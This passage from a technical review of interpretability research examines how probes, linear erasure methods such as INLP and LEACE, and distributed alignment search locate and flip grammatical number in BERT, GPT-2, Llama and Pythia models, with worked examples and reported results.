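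$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{their hidden states}),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $i$ blocks.

Encoding the singular or plural labels of 1,000 sentences would take 1,000 bits without a probe. If the probe needs only ten examples to give each correct label a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits and the total is about 160. If the probe is no better than guessing until it has seen 500 examples, and then reaches the same probability, the total is about 576. Both probes end up equally accurate, but grammatical number was much easier to find in the first case.

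Description length separated real from random part-of-speech tags in ELMo much more clearly than accuracy did. A multilayer probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones, but the description lengths were about 96,000 and 515,000 bits. Description length also allows a fair comparison of linear and multilayer probes for subject number, because a more flexible probe scores better only if it needs fewer examples or makes better predictions. Like accuracy, it measures only what a probe can read out.

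### A nonlinear probe for syntax

Early results on harder syntactic tasks suggested that linear probes missed some information, though the evidence was mixed. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent, and a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0. When they chose settings for selectivity, the bilinear probe scored 91.0 and the probe with one hidden layer scored 90.5, but a probe with two hidden layers still scored 92.8.

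White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tested for nonlinearity without giving the probe more parameters. They started from the structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert$ between two words' hidden states approximates the number of steps between the words in the sentence's dependency tree. In "The key to the cabinets turns", "turns" is one step from "key" and two from "cabinets". Joining the closest words then recovers a tree. White and colleagues replaced the distance with

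$$d_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which comes from a standard nonlinear similarity function, the radial basis function (RBF). On multilingual BERT, this raised the share of correct links in all six languages they tried, for example from 58.0 to 62.8 per cent in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found an RBF probe more effective than a linear one on BERT.

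White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, and they noted that their formula resembles the one for attention. The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that a linear map exists that does as well as the RBF probe, but the original training method failed to find it. For any given $B$, the new distance grows whenever the old one does, so both put all pairs of words in the same order. The tree-building procedure depends only on that order, so using the RBF probe's learned $B$ with the ordinary distance would give exactly the same trees.

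This fits White and colleagues' account of the training, in which the exponential flattens out for distant words, so training concentrates on getting neighbours right. The RBF probe was the best at ordering all the distances in only two of the six languages, and in English it was worse than the linear probe. None of these experiments tested agreement, but they give a reason not to treat one linear probe's failure as the failure of all linear maps.

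### Decodable but not needed

A model may not depend on the information a probe finds in it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, whose agreement experiment came up earlier, mainly concerns strings such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Its two-layer, one-head transformers could solve this by attending to the right opening bracket. Probes could also read out each position's nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, and, less well, the distance between two brackets in the tree.

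The researchers then removed these probes' directions from the hidden states. Removing the depth directions had little or no effect. Removing the two main distance directions left accuracy unchanged, although removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points. By contrast, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

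When the researchers removed the decoded directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 points, though removing them from the hidden states had little effect. They infer that the directions help determine where the head attends.

The sentences in the agreement experiment had up to three prepositional phrases, each with a noun that was randomly singular or plural. The model's accuracy was above 99 per cent however many phrases there were, which rules out matching the verb to the nearest noun. A probe could read subject number almost perfectly, and in most training runs the model's accuracy fell to chance when the researchers blocked the attention link from subject to verb.

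The model can't do the task without subject number, so this result doesn't support the study's claim to have found another case of something decodable but not causally necessary. Blocking the link hurts performance because the number no longer arrives. At most, a particular direction at a particular place might be unnecessary. Showing that would require removing the number direction, and the researchers report no such test for agreement. Their copying results are also less informative than they look. Once the correct state is restored after the last attention step, the rest of the computation must produce the original answer, as they acknowledge for the bracket models. If they instead copied the embedding of the verb marker, that could not have helped, because the marker is the same in every sentence.

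### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

An ineffective direction may also mean that the probe found the wrong one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed how this can happen with probes trained by least squares. They compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If we describe $n$ hidden states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight on each component $v$ is

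$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is the component's covariance with the target $f$ and $\sigma_v^2$ is its variance. Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight, because the formula divides by its tiny variance.

Suppose one component encodes subject number, with a variance of 4 and a covariance with number of 0.8, and another is almost constant, with a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.2 and 10, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along the second component. The probe can still read number well, because each component contributes its weight times its activation, and the second component's activations are tiny. But changing the hidden state along the probe's direction mostly changes the second component, which has nothing to do with number. With $\lambda/n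 = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.195 and 0.01, and the direction is nearly right.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes for birth year on the last token of the name at layer 8. Then they replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade moved accordingly. For comparison, they trained a direction on the results of such swaps, using distributed alignment search (DAS).

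| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

All errors are mean squared errors. The least-squares probe gave the most accurate readout but was useless for intervention, where its error of 13.7 was the same as with no change. The ridge probe's readout was less accurate, but intervening with it roughly halved that error. Its direction was also much closer to the one from DAS, although it was trained only on the birth years.

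As the regularisation penalty grew, the error after the swap fell and then rose again, so Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by trying out interventions. Choosing it by reading accuracy alone would have led them close to the wrong direction. Testing on held-out data would have exposed the problem on Llama, where the least-squares probe's reading error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones.

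It would not have done so on their other test case, a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a small random process. There the least-squares probe read held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, and changing the model along its directions still had almost no effect. But 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight lay on one component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which could be little more than rounding error. The Llama result is therefore more relevant to ordinary language models.

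Emneby and colleagues did not test agreement. Their theory covers least-squares probes for continuous quantities such as birth year. Probes for subject number usually choose between two labels with the logistic formula above, a case they leave to future work. The danger probably applies to agreement too, because the datasets are small. A CausalGym task has 400 training examples and a hidden state in Pythia-70m has 512 entries, so an unpenalised least-squares probe can generally fit any labels exactly along many different directions. If an experimenter erased one of those directions and the verb stayed the same, the model might still be using subject number along another.

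## What happens when grammatical number is erased or flipped along a line

A probe can find a direction that tracks grammatical number, but the model may not use that direction to predict verbs. To test whether it does, an experimenter changes the hidden state along the direction and checks which verb the model then predicts. If the model uses the direction, erasing the component along it should reduce the model's accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" to chance, and flipping the component should make the model predict the wrong verb.

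### Erasing by projection

For a linear probe with weights $w$, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

removes the component of a hidden state that lies along $w$. The value $w \cdot Ph$ is then zero for every sentence, so the probe is useless. A new probe trained on the projected states may still work, however, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, trains another classifier on the result, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing the more common label. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

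Suppose hidden states have two entries. States with plural subjects scatter around $(2, 1)$ and states with singular subjects around $(-2, -1)$, and within each group the first entry varies more than the second. Training gives less weight to the noisier entry, so the probe might end up with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ instead of the line through the two centres. At the plural centre $w \cdot h = 2$, so erasing moves it to

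$$(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6).$$

The singular centre moves to $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The centres are still apart, so a second probe can distinguish most plural states from singular ones. The second round of INLP removes the direction this probe uses, which leaves nothing of the original state. Projecting along the line through the two centres would have brought them together in one step and kept the other dimension.

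Flipping along $w$ subtracts the component twice, which moves the plural centre to $(-0.4, -2.2)$. The first probe now classifies it as singular, but its component along $(0.8, -0.6)$ is still 1. If later layers use that second direction, the verb may not change. Reversing both components gives $(-2, -1)$, which is the singular centre.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that INLP can remove more directions than it needs to. Their alternative, RLACE, fixes the number of directions $k$ in advance and solves a minimax problem,

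$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\, \theta^\top P x_n\big),$$

where $x_n$ is a hidden state, $y_n$ its label, $\ell$ the prediction error and $\mathcal{P}_k$ the set of projections that remove $k$ directions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to predict the label as well as possible from the projected states, while adjusting $P$ to make the prediction as bad as possible. For linear regression there is an exact solution, which removes only the direction of the covariance between states and labels. INLP starts from the least-squares direction, which also divides by the variances and so gives noisier entries less weight, as in the two-dimensional example above. Classification has no known exact solution, so RLACE widens $\mathcal{P}_k$ to its convex hull, which makes the problem easier to optimise, and alternates small steps in $\theta$ and $P$.

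Removing fewer directions does less harm to the other information in the state. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared a single targeted projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each projection also shortens the vectors, which approach zero after enough rounds.

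### Where BERT needs the subject's number

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used INLP to find where BERT relies on number. BERT-base has 12 layers and predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The researchers took Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, hid the verb, and compared BERT's probabilities for the singular and plural forms. They then erased number at one layer, either at the subject noun or at the hidden verb, and ran the remaining layers.

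| Layer | Directions erased at the noun | Fall in accuracy (points) | Directions erased at the hidden verb | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

A 32-point drop in accuracy is probably close to the largest erasure could cause, because guessing the more common form is right about two-thirds of the time on these sentences. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, and never by more than 1 after layer 0.

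BERT depends on the grammatical number at the noun in the early layers and at the masked verb in the last three. At layers 7 and 8, erasing the number at either position alone has little effect. By then the number seems to be available at several tokens, so later layers can still get it from another token.

The researchers also blocked attention to the subject. Blocking it for every token from layer 2 to layer 8 lowered performance by up to about 40 points, while blocking it only for the hidden verb lowered performance by about 10. They conclude that most of the number information reaches the verb through other tokens. The comparison is imperfect because the broader block also cuts those tokens off from all other information about the subject, including its meaning.

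BERT encoded number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the noun did not impair its predictions, nor did erasing the noun directions at the hidden verb. In the first six layers the two directions were roughly opposite, and a probe trained on verbs systematically gave nouns the wrong number. Lasri and colleagues suggest that words like "hit", which is both a singular noun and a plural verb, may be responsible. Yet one linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together classified both perfectly. Erasing the directions learned by this mixed probe affected BERT's predictions at the noun but had little effect at the hidden verb. So the mixed probe could identify a verb's number from a direction, but BERT mostly used a different one.

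### Why flipping is a different test from removal

Erasure experiments are hard to interpret partly because the erased property may still be recoverable. When Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still got 85.0 per cent right. INLP is designed only to stop linear classifiers, and a transformer's later layers are not linear. If a model's verbs stay correct after linear erasure, those layers might still be recovering number.

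Erasing number can also remove other information. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, adapted from earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, of a hypothetical language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Anything in the hidden state that encodes which of the two verbs comes next also predicts number, so an eraser that removes every trace of number must also remove the choice of verb. If accuracy then falls, the loss of number information may not be the cause.

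Lasri and colleagues' random directions don't fully answer this objection, because 48 random directions are unlikely to carry anything that correlates with number. Their exchange of noun and verb directions is better evidence, because those directions do encode number somewhere in BERT, yet removing the noun directions at verbs and the verb directions at nouns did no harm.

Flipping gives a more specific prediction than erasure. A successful flip should push accuracy in choosing between "is" and "are" towards zero, whereas general damage to the state should push it towards 50 per cent, since damage would not be expected to favour the wrong form systematically. Any information about number left outside the chosen directions would also work against the flip, so a full reversal is unlikely to happen by accident.

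AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced, turns INLP from an eraser into a method for moving states. Let $w_1, \dots, w_m$ be the directions from INLP, scaled to length one, and let $h_N$ be what remains of $h$ after erasing them all. The method computes two new states,

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h_N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

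Each direction $w_i$ defines a plane that separates the two classes. The state $h^{+}$ lies on the positive side of all these planes and $h^{-}$ on the negative side, whichever side $h$ started on. The constant $\alpha$ sets their distance from the planes. A plain reflection instead reverses every component, so its result depends on where the state began.

### Moving the verb into the relative clause

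The AlterRep study changed whether BERT treats a word as part of a relative clause, rather than flipping number. In "The skater the officers love [is] happy", the verb in brackets should agree with "skater", because it is outside the clause "the officers love". If the hidden state at the verb wrongly encoded that the verb was inside the clause, BERT should be more likely to make it agree with "officers".

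To find the clause directions, Ravfogel and colleagues generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause and trained INLP to separate words inside a clause from words outside. All the verbs were in the past tense, where singular and plural forms look the same, so the directions were unlikely to pick up overt agreement. The researchers kept eight directions, set $\alpha$ to 4, and changed the state at the hidden verb one layer at a time.

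The researchers measured errors as the wrong form's share of the total probability given to "is" and "are". In sentences where the two nouns differed in number, moving the verb "inside" the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Moving it "outside" lowered the share by at most 2 points, but BERT already had the right answer in about 95 per cent of these sentences. Among the sentences it originally got wrong, the share fell by up to 16 points. Sentences without an attractor did not change significantly, as the researchers had predicted, because both nouns take the same verb form. Random eight-dimensional subspaces did not produce this pattern.

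Probes could identify words inside relative clauses at every layer, but only changes in the middle layers, 5 to 8, had the predicted effect. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, though less strongly. A linear change can therefore affect how BERT picks the right noun, as well as the number it passes on. The effect is modest. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn against concluding much from a failed intervention, because later nonlinear layers may transform the altered state in unexpected ways.

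### Reversing BERT's verbs

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, flipped number itself. They used sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", hid "is", and counted BERT as correct if it gave "is" a higher probability than "are". For each layer, they collected 4,000 hidden states at subject nouns, half of them plural, and ran INLP to get perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ of length one. They then replaced each state with

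$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot b_j)\, b_j.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases the components, and setting it to 2 reflects them. Hao and Linzen tried $\alpha$ = 2, 3 and 5 with $k$ = 2, 4 and 8 directions. They concentrated on $\alpha = 5$ and $k = 8$, which had the greatest effect; the other settings gave the same pattern more weakly. Setting $\alpha$ to 5 reverses the sign of each component and makes it four times its original size, which matches the strength of AlterRep's flips at its setting of 4.

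Before the intervention, BERT chose the correct verb 91.7 per cent of the time. Flipping the states of all tokens at layer 8 made it choose the wrong verb 84.6 per cent of the time. Flipping only the subject's state at that layer had a much weaker effect, and BERT still chose the correct verb 57.5 per cent of the time.

The effect of flipping only the subject depended on whether other words also showed its number. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. In sentences like this, flipping the subject alone at any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, as did flipping every token. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. Flipping the subject in such sentences had no effect, either alone or together with "admires". By the middle layers, the subject's number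 must therefore be available at other positions too.

From layer 10 on, the directions learned at subject nouns no longer worked at all. Hao and Linzen suspected that they were looking at the wrong token, so they trained new directions at the position of the hidden verb. Flipping along these at layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6 per cent, even when they changed only that position. Lasri and colleagues found that nouns and verbs have separate number directions, which helps explain why the subject's directions failed there. The encoding of number therefore starts at the subject in the embedding layer, spreads over several positions in the layers between, especially when the sentence has redundant cues, and ends at the verb in the last layer.

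To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the same flip to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT became no worse at predicting them. Flipping eight random directions instead increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8 on average. The main results were similar in 25 versions of BERT that started training from different random values.

This intervention is the strongest early evidence for a linear account of agreement. Earlier interventions had mostly made models somewhat worse, while this one switched BERT to the opposite number with few signs of other damage. The formula reverses the sign of a state's component along the line, which only works if singular and plural states lie on opposite sides of zero. If plural states had a component of 3 and singular ones a component of 1, reversing the sign would put both on the singular side. The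 high rate of wrong verbs suggests that BERT's code is more symmetrical than that. It also looks more symmetrical than the code Solinsky and Pakhomov later described in Pythia-70m, where only the plural is marked.

Hao and Linzen's description of BERT's choice of verb as "entirely driven by linear feature encodings" is too strong. Their main result comes from flipping number in every token, including the attractor, so we can't tell from it which noun's number BERT was using. Flipping the subject alone in sentences without redundant cues is better evidence. But the subject is the first noun in all these sentences, so the directions might encode the number of the first noun rather than of the subject, the same ambiguity as in CausalGym. Hao and Linzen also contrast their result with the much smaller effects in the AlterRep study, but that study changed clause boundaries rather than number,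 so the comparison is little help in judging how much of BERT's encoding of number is linear.

They acknowledge that other factors, such as meaning and context, may influence the verb in natural text. They also note that a failed flip would not have ruled out a linear code, since INLP might have missed it. The success of linear maps does not show whether nonlinear ones would work better; testing that requires comparing the two directly on the same model.

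### One direction in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Guerner and colleagues studied the question in models that predict the next word from left to right. They asked how much of the information about a verb's number lies in a single direction of the last hidden state. They calculated this from the model's own predictions instead of training a probe to measure it.

They split each hidden state $H$ into a part inside the concept subspace, $H_\parallel$, and a perpendicular remainder, $H_\perp$. An ideal subspace for number meets four criteria:

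- Erasure: the remainder contains no information about number.
- Encapsulation: the part inside the subspace contains all of it.
- Containment: the part inside the subspace contains nothing else about the next word.
- Stability: the remainder keeps everything else about the next word.

The "walk" and "go" example shows why the first criterion needs care. Even if the subspace is exactly right, the remainder may predict number through the choice of verb. Guerner and colleagues therefore measure information after breaking the link between the two parts, by combining the number part of one hidden state with the remainder of another. With $I$ for ordinary mutual information, $I_q$ for the version with independent parts and $C$ for number, they report erasure as

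$$1 - \frac{I_q(C; H_\perp)}{I(C; H)},$$

which is 1 if the remainder contains no number information. They define similar ratios for the other criteria.

They found the direction with LEACE, a more recent linear erasure method that has an exact solution, using Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. For verbal number, the results were:

| | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 |
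| Erasure without breaking the link | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 |

By this measure, removing one direction eliminates roughly three-quarters of the information about number and does almost no damage to the rest. (The stability ratio can exceed 1 because its two terms come from different distributions.) But the direction alone preserves only about half of the number information. In GPT-2 large, the direction accounts for 52 per cent and the remainder for 22 per cent when measured separately, a total of 74 per cent. The missing quarter might mean that number is partly nonlinear, or that LEACE chose a slightly wrong direction because of correlations in the text. Guerner and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data.

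Although the number direction was incomplete, changing the hidden state along it was enough to control the verb. To make the model favor a singular verb after "The kids", the researchers replaced the hidden state's component along this direction with components from contexts that call for singular verbs, leaving the rest unchanged. They averaged the model's predictions over many such replacements and checked whether it favored, for example, "walks" over "walk". Both models favored the target form almost as often as they had originally favored the correct one. Erasing the direction instead mainly lowered accuracy where the correct verb was plural, which was the less common case.

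Guerner and colleagues intervened on the last hidden state, where the softmax formula already guarantees a direction for each pair of verb forms. They also showed that a single direction works for many verbs. They argue that their measures show how a model uses number as well as whether it does. That holds for the final step, where the hidden state determines the verb, but they did not trace how information about number got there from the subject.

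The method also failed in one of Guerner and colleagues' tests, on grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2. Erasure was 0.57 and encapsulation 0.34, and after they replaced the component, the model chose the requested form less often than it had chosen the correct form after erasure alone. They attribute the failure to the French model, which is smaller and had less training data, and note that smaller English GPT-2 models also did notably worse on verbal number.

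## Linear alignments trained on the model's own behaviour

Hao and Linzen first trained classifiers to separate singular from plural hidden states, then tested whether the resulting directions affected the verb. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Emneby and colleagues used as a comparison in their work on birth years, instead searches directly for a direction that changes the model's output in the desired way, whether or not that direction would make a good classifier.

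### How distributed alignment search works

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The experimenter first writes down the algorithm. For agreement, it could be "find the subject's number, store it, and choose the verb form that matches", which has one intermediate variable, the stored number. The experimenter then picks a place in the network, such as the hidden state at the last token after layer 8, and tests whether some part of that state behaves like the stored number.

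Earlier methods looked for such variables in individual neurons, trying one group after another. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can fail. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. It outputs "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden neuron mixes the two. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28.

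Suppose an experimenter copies the first neuron's value from the second run into the first. The hidden values add up to 1.54 and the answer stays "false", although changing the first input from 0 to 1 should have made it "true". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is "true". The network stores the two inputs separately, but each is spread across both neurons.

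In a real model nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it from pairs of sentences. Take "The authors near the senators" as the base and "The author near the senators" as the source. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the hidden states at the chosen place, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
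4. Let the model continue from the changed state. The algorithm predicts "is", because the stored number now comes from the source.
5. Adjust $R$ so that the model gives "is" a higher probability.

Training changes only $R$, leaving the model's weights and the algorithm fixed. The experimenter chooses the layer, the token and $k$, usually by repeating the search for many combinations. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable function could replace the rotation, and later studies have tried nonlinear functions.

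If $k = 1$, only the first row of $R$ matters. This is a direction $a$ of length one, and the new state is

$$h^* = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b) \cdot a\big)\, a.$$

Let $h_b = (2, 1)$, $h_s = (-2, 1)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The difference $h_s - h_b$ is $(-4, 0)$, and its component along $a$ is $-2.4$. The new state is therefore

$$(2, 1) - 2.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.56, -0.92).$$

Its value along $a$ is $-0.4$, the same as the source's, while its component perpendicular to $a$ is still the base's.

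Whether this is a good direction depends on what the rest of the model does with the state. Suppose the log odds of "are" to "is" equal the first entry, and the model considers no other words. The base favours "are" and the source favours "is". After the swap the first entry is 0.56, so "is" has a probability of only 0.36. DAS minimises the surprisal of the verb that the algorithm predicts,

$$-\sum \log p^*(y_s \mid b, s),$$

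summed over the training pairs. This pair contributes 1.01. With $a = (1, 0)$, the swap would produce the source state exactly, "is" would have a probability of 0.88, and the contribution would fall to 0.13. Training therefore turns $a$ towards the first axis.

Geiger and colleagues found several cases in which every swap had the predicted effect (an IIA of 100 per cent), but even then the swapped part may not hold the variable itself. They studied a BERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", but a second rotation inside that subspace isolated the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the model still represented the two words separately and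 had not yet reduced them to a yes-or-no answer. A large subspace at "authors" could likewise hold the whole word, including its number, though a single direction has much less room for this.

### Seven ways to choose a direction

Arora and colleagues used the one-dimensional swap to compare seven methods on CausalGym. They put each method's direction into the formula above, so the methods differed only in how they chose $a$. Besides DAS, three methods use the labels:

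- A linear probe supplies its weights.
- Difference in means subtracts the average singular state from the average plural one, $\mu_1 - \mu_2$.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$.

The other three methods do not use the labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, k-means sorts the states into two clusters and uses the line between their centres, and the last method picks a random direction.

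They ran the comparison on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For Pythia-1B, the averages over all 29 tasks were:

| Method | Log odds-ratio | Control-task selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

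DAS had the highest log odds-ratio at every model size, and the probe came second. LDA did barely better than a random direction, although it uses the labels. This is probably because $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variances, the same problem that Emneby and colleagues found with least-squares probes. In all but the two smallest models, the hidden states also have more dimensions than there are training examples (400), so the covariance matrix can't be estimated well. Difference in means doesn't divide by the variances, and it did nearly as well as the probe.

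The probe's score also depended on avoiding the same problem. In Pythia-70m, it scored 1.72 without a penalty on large weights and 2.70 with a strong one. Arora and colleagues left the reason open, but later work by Emneby and colleagues offers a likely explanation. DAS also needed tuning. Raising its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 increased its score in Pythia-70m from 5.6 to 7.6.

The DAS score of 10.74 is surprising because replacing the whole hidden state in Pythia-1B scored only 4.23. The whole state contains everything the source sentence could contribute there, yet changing a single direction had two and a half times the effect.

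For example, suppose again that the verb depends only on the first entry, and that the base and source states are $(2, 1.5)$ and $(-2, -1.5)$. Replacing the whole state moves the first entry from 2 to −2, which gives a log odds-ratio of 4. A swap along $a = (0.95, 0.32)$ moves it to about −2.5, which gives a log odds-ratio of 4.5. The swap moves the first entry further because it turns part of the difference in the second entry into movement along the first axis. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, so this extra movement can be much larger, and in extreme cases it can account for the whole effect.

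### What the control task measures

Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to measure how much of a method's score comes from its flexibility. They kept the sentences and their two classes, but replaced the expected verbs with "dog" for one class and "give" for the other, regardless of what the model would normally predict. They calculated selectivity by subtracting the control score from the real score at each layer and position, then combined the differences in the same way as the headline scores.

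For this test, DAS trains a new direction with "dog" and "give" as its targets. The probe returns the same direction as on the real task, because it does not use the model's output and its two classes contain the same sentences as before. There is no particular reason to expect that direction to favour "dog" or "give". In Pythia-1B, the control therefore lowered DAS's score by 7.4 points and slightly raised the probe's. DAS was still slightly more selective than the probe in the three smallest models, but the probe was more selective from 160 million parameters upwards. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, even difference in means was more selective than DAS, by 2.85 to 2.48.

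Low selectivity shows that DAS can produce large effects where the model has no mechanism to find. DAS even had some effect in Pythia-1B before any training. A high DAS score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a probe, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to DAS because the probe had no chance to fit the control task. Low selectivity does not show that DAS found the wrong direction for "is" and "are", because it learned a different direction for "dog" and "give".

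### The scores on agreement alone

The averages over 29 tasks exaggerate how much DAS gains on agreement. These are Pythia-1B's scores on the three tasks that test agreement between a subject and its verb:

| Construction | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | Whole state | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 5.81 | 4.78 | 3.86 | 4.91 | 4.74 | 6.26 |
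| Subject relative clause | 6.62 | 5.23 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 4.13 | 6.97 |
| Object relative clause | 5.30 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 4.44 | 3.94 | 6.55 |

Averaged over all tasks, DAS scored almost three times as high as the probe, but on agreement it scored only 12 to 27 per cent higher. Its very high scores came from other tasks. On one set of garden-path sentences, whose beginnings mislead the reader about their structure, DAS scored 22.09, while replacing the whole state scored 3.20. On agreement, the probe's single direction had nearly as much effect as replacing the whole state, or slightly more. This is good evidence, independent of DAS, that one direction at the best position in each layer is enough to pass on the subject's number.

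DAS also did not always find the most effective direction. For object relative clauses in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe achieved a log odds-ratio of 6.16 and DAS achieved 5.82. DAS was trained for only 100 steps, and it maximised the target verb's probability among all words, whereas the log odds-ratio compares only the two verbs.

PCA scored below 0.4 on all three agreement tasks, compared with 2.07 over all tasks. The sentences differ in their nouns and prepositions as well as in the subject's number, and these other differences apparently account for most of the variance.

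The selectivity figures for agreement have a separate flaw, because the control word "give" is a plural verb form. The probe's selectivity is 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than its score on the real task, so its swaps must have shifted the control words in the wrong direction. This would happen if "give" replaced "is", because making the subject singular would lower the probability of "give" when the control task calls for it. The same gain appears when the whole state is swapped, which requires no fitted direction. Part of the probe's advantage over DAS on agreement may therefore come from the choice of control words.

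All these scores are averages over layers, so they don't show where in the sentence grammatical number is represented at each layer. Arora and colleagues mapped effects by layer and position for two other constructions. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", "no" allows "any" to come next. The most effective place to swap this information moved from "that" in the early layers to "has" in the middle layers and "landed" in the later ones. DAS found larger effects than the probe, but the two mostly agreed on the best positions, so the location of an effect may be more trustworthy than its size.

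### An axis from gradients

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* also uses the model's outputs to find a direction, but without training on interventions. For each sentence beginning, it defines a margin,

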